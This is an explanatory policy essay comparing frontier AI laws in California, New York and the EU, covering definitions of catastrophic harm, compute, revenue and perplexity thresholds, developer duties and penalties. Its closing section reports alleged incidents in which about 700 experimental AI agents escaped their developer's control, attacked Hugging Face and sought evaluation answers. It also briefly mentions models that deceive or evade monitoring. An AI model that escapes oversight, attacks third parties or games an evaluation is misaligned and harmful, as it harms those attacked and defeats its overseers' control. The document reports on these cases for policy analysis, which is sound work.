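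The other argument for a longer list is that some harms are already happening. Goodwin observes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk over more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Legislators can study how these problems have hurt people, as in the Dutch benefits scandal, but must rely on forecasts for most catastrophes. Victims can reasonably ask why the law should wait to address a known harm, although such a harm does not automatically deserve priority over an uncertain but much larger one.

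### Whether other laws can deal with the rest

Supporters of a short list reply that a frontier law does not have to cover every harm, because medical regulators can deal with health apps, employment law with hiring software and consumer law with scams. SB 53 leaves those laws in place, stating that its duties apply in addition to duties under other laws.

The states that passed frontier laws were also working on other AI laws. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that Illinois's frontier bill was one of eight in a package. Other state bills have dealt with companion chatbots and mental health treatment, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

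The reply is fairly convincing for the health app. People harmed by the app know who gave them the advice and can sue, and a medical regulator understands drug doses better than an office that handles emergencies. The app's maker also knows how patients use it, which the developer of the underlying model may not.

Leaving hiring software to other laws is right in principle but has worked less well in practice. Employers and software makers can test how a ranking affects applicants better than the model's developer can. But Colorado's original law never took effect, and the EU's rules do not apply yet. A legislator who leaves a harm to another law should check that the law is in force.

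Large-scale manipulation is a harder case, because no single regulator is responsible for what people discuss with chatbots. The AI Act bans some manipulative AI, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* finds that the ban has a high threshold and some highly subjective elements. In the United States, constitutional protection of speech would limit a similar ban. Testing models before release is a more modest measure, and only the developer can do it thoroughly. Google DeepMind (2026) has added harmful manipulation to its safety framework on an exploratory basis. The harm is difficult to define because a model that talks people out of smoking uses many of the same skills as one that deceives voters.

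Human-directed cyberattacks are easier to define, and other laws cover them poorly. Criminal law can punish a hacker who is caught, but it does not require the developer to check beforehand how much its model would help. California could close this gap by removing the oversight condition for cyberattacks and expanding its definition to cover expert-level help to human attackers. The existing floors would still exclude minor attacks. Developers that follow the EU code already have to assess this risk.

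## How laws decide which developers are covered

Besides defining catastrophic harm, a law needs a trigger, which is a fact about a model, its use or its developer that determines whether the developer has to comply. The ideal trigger would be the danger itself, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before training it, so legislators use stand-ins such as computing power and money. A poor stand-in covers developers who pose little danger or misses some who pose a great deal.

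Laws usually use training compute as a proxy to decide which developers to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times higher, at 10^26.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

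N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. The model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

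Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is almost ten times the EU's threshold but just under the American one. Developers usually then do post-training, in which they reward the model for good answers or teach it particular skills. SB 53 counts the operations used in post-training, so another 5 × 10^24 would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26 and make the model a frontier model in California.

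SB 53 would apparently not cover a start-up that downloaded the model and did only the last step itself, because the law covers developers who use, or intend to use, the full amount of compute themselves. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and estimates of their training compute count only that fraction. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the EU's threshold. If it had used every parameter for every token, the total would have been about 18 times higher.

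A compute threshold suits a law that has to apply early. Developers must budget for compute before training starts, so they know in advance whether they will be covered. SB 53, for example, applies as soon as a developer begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. If coverage depended on capability tests, developers would not know in advance.

It is hard to decide which operations count toward a compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should count the compute it uses to generate artificial training data, restart a run that crashed, or try an experimental technique that failed to improve the model. If models keep learning after release, part of the compute used to serve customers might count as well.

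These choices can decide whether the law applies. Suppose the developer in the example skips post-training but has an older model of the same size write 6 trillion of the training tokens. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, for a total of 4.8 × 10^24. If those operations count, the new model passes 10^26. A recital in the AI Act says that generating such data counts, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, states with the same threshold could therefore cover different models, and a developer near the line would have a reason to choose the most convenient method of counting.

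### Why compute is losing its grip on capability

A compute threshold works best when bigger training runs are the main way to build more capable models. Three developments have weakened that link.

Developers have found ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and American laws would no longer cover new models that had it. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The compute figure includes post-training, according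 to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A reply to that post notes that the company's largest models, such as Mythos, may still have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and training one such model makes a company a frontier developer. But many of the law's duties concern frontier models, so they don't cover a capable model below that threshold, even one built by a frontier developer.

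Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, widens the gap between a model's training compute and its capabilities. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens this way takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold, even though the small model acquires some of what the large one learned. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

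Developers also spend more compute when a model is running. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem step by step before answering, and does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. The extra thinking adds nothing to its training compute. Even if it were counted, a 400-billion-parameter model writing a million tokens of reasoning uses only about 8 × 10^17 operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of the American threshold. A user can also run dozens of small models as a team, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume such a team is safer than one large model.

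The best score on a broad index of AI capability rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models like o1. Compute still matters a great deal, as McCandlish also said, but a threshold on training runs counts only part of the compute.

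### How many models pass each line

Epoch AI's most recent list of large models includes 33 that took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that probably took less but may have reached that threshold. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The 33 models come from 12 developers, and the total cost of compliance depends more on the number of developers than on the number of models.

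The list only covers models up to mid-2025, so the current numbers must be higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and about 235 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

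Counts like these tend to be too low, because most leading developers keep their training compute secret and Epoch AI bases its forecasts on models whose compute is known or estimated. The counts also miss models that developers never announce, and Epoch AI's database leaves out many models that are neither famous nor highly cited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same data, describes the data as "not a census".

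Estimates of a model's training compute can be too high or too low. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may not have crossed the American threshold. McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute. A regulator that relied on public estimates would overlook some models and wrongly suspect others, which is a good reason to make developers report their own totals.

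### Small but dangerous models

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that regulating models by size misses small, specialised ones, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

The objection about size has since become stronger. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues, writing at Newsom's request, included DeepSeek's R1, which builds on V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B among their examples of frontier models. Epoch AI's figure for a larger model of the same generation implies that QwQ-32B's initial training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Both systems fall below even the EU's threshold, yet California's own advisers regarded them as frontier models.

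A model that learns from DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a dangerous virus even if it was trained with much less compute than a leading chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, therefore set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

Lowering the threshold for every model would impose a large compliance burden. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 operations to train, and most of them posed no special danger. A separate threshold for biological models avoids that burden, but legislators can only set such thresholds for dangers they already know about.

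The more general problem is that dangerous abilities spread. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, by October 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. A law that covers only the leading developers can therefore give warning of dangerous abilities and delay them, but it can't keep them from everyone else for long. Newsom was right that small models can escape a compute threshold. That supports adding other triggers for small models, but it is a weak reason to leave the largest ones unregulated.

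### Triggers based on money

Revenue is easy to measure because companies already calculate it for tax and investors. SB 53 counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by moving its model into a small subsidiary. Combined with a compute threshold, the $500 million revenue test mainly exempts smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Without the compute threshold, it would also cover large companies in other industries, such as supermarkets.

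The revenue test leaves out developers with low revenue, whether or not their models are dangerous. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, though it can afford a huge training run. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue jumps from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028.

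Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed compute threshold would cover ever more ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so the bill's sponsor added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If prices fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost $68 million two years later and fall below the bill's cost threshold.

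That helps if the model has become ordinary by then, but it is harmful if the model is still dangerous. Developers who train models efficiently can also escape a cost test from the start. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

A third possible test is a developer's total annual spending on research and development. This covers companies that train many efficient models, as well as well-funded laboratories with no sales. However, the total depends on how accountants divide costs such as those of chips used both to train new models and to answer customers' questions.

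### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for a spending trigger, in a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House's science office in 2025. They divide AI rules into model-based rules, which apply to models with certain properties, use-based rules, which apply to what people do with AI, and entity-based rules, which apply to companies. They want frontier law to rely mainly on entity-based rules. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one.

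Their main argument is that many serious risks do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a developer owns a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains such information. Testing either model alone could miss what the two could do together.

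Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because developers keep changing and running their systems after release. American regulators approve medicines one by one, because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. But much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight.

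Regulating companies also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law that requires a report for each new model has to define which of these changes create a new model. An entity-based law could instead require regular reports on any major new abilities the developer has found in any of its systems.

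Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against use-based law is strongest for dangers that arise during training. If a model learns to deceive people, its users can do little about it and may be the victims. Use-based rules can also cover much more than their drafters intend. A Texas bill considered in early 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed both documents to post a job advertisement on a social network, because the network's algorithm decides who sees it. They leave room for some use-based rules, but do not discuss narrow systems such as software for processing insurance claims.

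A developer could try to evade an entity-based law by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such splitting would be easy to spot with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. This is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for a developer that relabels research as customer service, because its corporate structure would stay the same.

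The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would need special rules even if these abilities spread.

They also expect that legislators would seldom need to change a spending threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But those companies' budgets can change quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending. A $1 billion threshold based on compute spending would have missed Anthropic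 in 2023, and if smaller rivals' budgets grow at a similar rate, it will cover many more firms within a few years.

Existing state laws are partly entity-based. California's SB 53 covers developers based on their models, but the extent of their duties depends on revenue, and some of those duties concern how the company runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan described this kind of mix of model-based and entity-based rules as a sensible intermediate step a few months before California adopted it.

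### Measured capability and official designation

Testing models for dangerous abilities would measure the danger more directly than thresholds based on compute or money. The first draft of SB 1047 included a version of this, covering models that could be expected to perform as well on standard tests as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This rule would have kept covering equally capable models as training became more efficient, but developers would have had to predict their models' scores before training. The legislature later removed the rule.

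Using capability tests to decide coverage also gives developers a reason not to run them, since a result could bring a developer under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful now, when the public learns about the risks of new models mostly from the companies that build them. Scores also depend on how much effort the tester makes, since the same model may fail a task on its own but succeed with better tools or more time.

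The AI Act's legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can accept or reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data and test results, how independently the model can act, and how many people use it. One criterion is whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

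Designation is the most direct answer to Newsom's objection, because it can cover one small model without covering hundreds of others. But officials must first discover and understand the model, perhaps after thousands of people have downloaded it. Developers also cannot be sure in advance whether officials will choose them, which is the same problem that vague standards create. California's law does not let officials designate models, so it will not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations until the legislature changes it.

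### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a yardstick that would follow models' abilities more closely than compute does. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p₁, the one after that p₂, and so on for n tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Raising that chance to one in five would reduce the perplexity to 5, and lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

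In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the technical case for perplexity as a yardstick and published the company's measurements. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this with perplexity, according to The Next Web. Their proposal is for an agreement among companies, but a law could also use a perplexity threshold to decide which developers it covers.

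Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. If better methods caused that acceleration, a compute threshold might have captured little of it.

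Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows.

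OpenAI's own models show that loss can be a poor guide to capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability measure, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining. Judged by loss, OpenAI would have seemed to make hardly any progress in that time.

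Kaplan also argued that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit would then push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

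Scores would also be hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz notes that developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which affect the score. OpenAI's test text came from its own private code. A regulator would need a shared test text that no developer had seen, and would have to replace it if it leaked.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise gives monitoring and AI's share of research work at least as much weight as the usual measures of performance. The evidence favours Kaplan on the main point, because the models that loss ranks wrongly differ by a wide margin. But loss measurements already exist for two leading laboratories, while measures of evasion are still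 immature. Loss would be useful for developers to report, but it would work poorly as the only trigger for legal duties.

### Banning precursors of superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, uses a different kind of trigger. It would outlaw AI systems that are superintelligent or have listed "precursor" traits, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, which said in its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law.

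The case for listing traits is that a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late, since nobody could enforce it safely once such a system existed. A list of traits also applies to models of any size, and developers cannot escape it by training more efficiently. But an early form of a dangerous trait may closely resemble a useful feature. Casar later gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Even that would need careful drafting, because OpenAI's researchers already rely on coding agents. Epoch AI found that the researchers' use of these agents was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026.

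A false alarm does far more harm under a ban than under a disclosure law, where it means some unnecessary paperwork. A ban therefore needs a much more precise trigger, but the traits that most worry people are among the hardest to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that researchers still dispute whether deception by models in experiments predicts how those models will behave in ordinary use.

| Trigger | False alarms | Misses | Ease of measurement | Ease of gaming |
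|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Inefficient or outdated models | Efficient, distilled or specialised models | Easy for the developer, hard for outsiders | Moderate, if the counting rules are loose |
| Revenue | Rich firms with minor AI projects, unless combined with compute | Well-funded laboratories with few sales | Very easy | Hard, if affiliates count |
| Training cost | Expensive failures | Capable models that were cheap to train | Fairly easy at market prices | Moderate |
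| Research spending | Big spenders with harmless models | Dangerous models from small firms | Fairly easy, apart from shared costs | Moderate, by relabelling research |
| Perplexity | Good predictors with little further training | Gains from reinforcement learning | Hard to compare across firms | Easy |
| Measured capability | Models that pass tests but could not cause real harm | Dangers that no test covers | Hard, and late | Fairly easy, by testing less |
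| Use | Many harmless everyday uses | Dangers that arise in training | Hard, because uses vary so much | Moderate, by describing the use differently |
| Official designation | Models that officials misjudge | Models that officials have not noticed | Slow, case by case | Hard, apart from lobbying |
| Listed traits | Useful systems with early forms of a trait | Dangerous traits not on the list | Hard | Fairly easy, by not looking |

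### Changing a threshold

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure, or add tests and other indicators, without a new law. Parliament and the member states can block these changes. The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to make them.

California gives its officials less power. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and covered developers, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers could tell in advance whether the law covered them, how simple the test would be, and whether outsiders could check it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. The current method is slower, but it prevents an agency from extending the law to many more companies on its own.

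Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary". They advise legislators to decide first what a policy is for, and to plan for replacing the measure as well as changing the number. The policy's purpose can determine whether the number should rise or fall. A law meant to monitor the most advanced models for unknown dangers should raise its compute threshold as training runs grow, or it will soon cover well-understood models. If the law is meant to control a known ability, such as expert help with a nerve agent, the threshold should fall as developers need less compute to build that ability.

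Both views appeared in a dispute over a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. The bill would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November, he warned that the cost would fall on smaller developers and help their richer rivals. The proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

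McCandlish's disclosure a few days later undercut that comparison. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. McCandlish said that the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because of the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic had supported that threshold for SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. Sacks's concern about start-ups is reasonable if compute is the only test. Adding a test for revenue or spending would address most of that concern, though start-ups would still be covered once they grew large enough.

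Legislators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models a year by 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with a total of more than 200 above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The number of covered models would stay manageable without regular amendments. But someone would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret, and a dangerous model could lose coverage because a rival had built a bigger one.

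SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, combines two tests. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. The spending test would exempt start-ups, but also any small firm with a dangerous model. The compute threshold, which is lower than SB 53's, would cover efficient models that SB 53 misses.

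## What covered developers must do

A law that covers the right developers still adds little safety if its duties are weak. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in March 2027. The company is a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, so all of the law's duties apply to it.

### The safety framework

Even before it has a model to release, the company must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. The California Legislature listed ten topics that the framework must address, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

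A framework should keep managers from deciding how much danger is acceptable just before a launch, when they have the most to gain from a lenient answer. But SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to each topic, and sets no minimum standard. Suppose a company's framework calls for extra safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate on a set of weapons-related tasks above 30%. If a new model raises the rate to 28%, the company can release the model without them. A rival with a 15% limit would have to add safeguards to the same model, and both companies would be obeying the law.

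The company can also change its own limit, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could apparently raise the limit to 40% the week before the launch and justify the change afterwards, with embarrassment as the main deterrent.

Under SB 53, a company tests its model for catastrophic risk because its own framework commits it to doing so; the law does not list any tests. The framework must describe how the company reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A serious assessment can find a dangerous ability while there is still time to deal with it, but the exercise becomes paperwork if the tests are too easy or if staff write up the review after management has fixed the launch date.

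### Reports to the public and the state

The company must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Independent researchers can then challenge weak tests. The company may put all this in its system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model, so the extra work may be small.

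The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full version for five years. Even so, a report could comply with the law while showing outsiders only that the model passed some tests of unknown difficulty.

Developers often use a model themselves for months before they release it, and the transparency report comes too late to cover that period. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries stay confidential, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the tests behind the assessments.

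### Reporting incidents

The company must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Early reports can help officials warn other potential victims and help other developers look for the same fault.

The 15 days start at discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. A larger weakness is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which leaves out most losses of control that hurt nobody.

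New York's RAISE Act defines a safety incident in much the same way as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whereas California gave the work to its Office of Emergency Services. The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| What the developer discovers | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code |
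|---|---|---|---|
| Its model seriously disrupts a power grid, with no injuries and $200 million in damage | No report | No report | 2 days |
| Thieves copy the model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A person dies after the developer loses control of the model | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| A person is seriously injured in the same way | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

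Under the EU code, developers must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These follow-up reports take staff time, but developers often file the first report before anyone knows the cause. In California, an amended report is optional.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may know that a company has skipped a test or hidden an incident, which makes them one of the few independent checks on its reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

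Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, give each complainant monthly updates, and share the complaints with directors every quarter. The process could become a formality if the investigators report to the managers the complaint is about, although the law keeps a complaint about a director from being shared with that director.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who is protected. The final text protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of dangers that break no law.

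Unlike the rest of SB 53, these protections apply to foundation models of any size, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. A safety researcher at Anthropic could therefore report a danger from an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the company would not have to publish a transparency report on it.

### Penalties

A large developer that breaks these reporting duties, makes a false statement about its risks or fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty, and the statute has no higher limit for repeat violations. For the company in the example, $1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for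 failing to do so.

New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission could not fine developers of systemic-risk models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the example company, that would be about $60 million.

### How the EU's duties differ

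The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer that faithfully followed its own weak framework would comply with California law but could still be breaking EU law.

To meet these duties under the code, a developer sets levels of risk in advance, with a margin for error, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends the Commission's AI Office its framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time of release. Officials get more information in Europe than in California, but the public is guaranteed less, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where these would help to reduce risk.

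Signing the code is optional. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

### What California took out

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required more than disclosure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to fully shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. This would have limited the damage from a model that escaped supervision or was obtained by people who would misuse it. Developers of openly downloadable models worried about this requirement, although the final bill did not make them responsible for copies they no longer controlled.

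The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, which rent out the chips that developers need, to check the identity and business purpose of any customer seeking enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators would have had to keep records and be able to cut the customer off. These checks could have revealed a developer that never told the state it existed, but they would have added duties for companies that build no models themselves. SB 53 has no equivalent, so California depends on developers to recognise that the law covers them.

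SB 1047 required annual outside audits, which Illinois has since adopted. SB 1047 also had much stronger remedies. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. At the prices in the earlier example, the company's model would have cost about $278 million to train, so the penalty limits would have been about $28 million and $83 million.

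Newsom objected to regulating models by size. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what models could do, and he asked a group of experts for the report that Bommasani and colleagues later wrote. The bill had drawn unusual opposition, with eight of California's own members of Congress intervening against it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

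Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, had also written SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said he based the new bill on the experts' principle of "trust, but verify". Critics thought the bill compromised too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

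### The record since January 2026

The leading developers have published frameworks, which is the duty that is easiest to check. In December 2025, Anthropic published one written for SB 53, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published theirs too. Most already had one, so the law's main effect was to make it binding.

The first prominent accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated this coding model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards against such models acting on their own aims. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

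A far more serious test came in July, when OpenAI lost control of experimental models during a cybersecurity evaluation. California alleges that about 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the evaluation.

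Pho reported that California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours if it covered the models involved. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. Wiener has since said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

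SB 1047's shutdown duty might have helped less than its reporting duty. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A company cannot shut down an escaped model in time if it doesn't know the model has escaped. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape for weeks.

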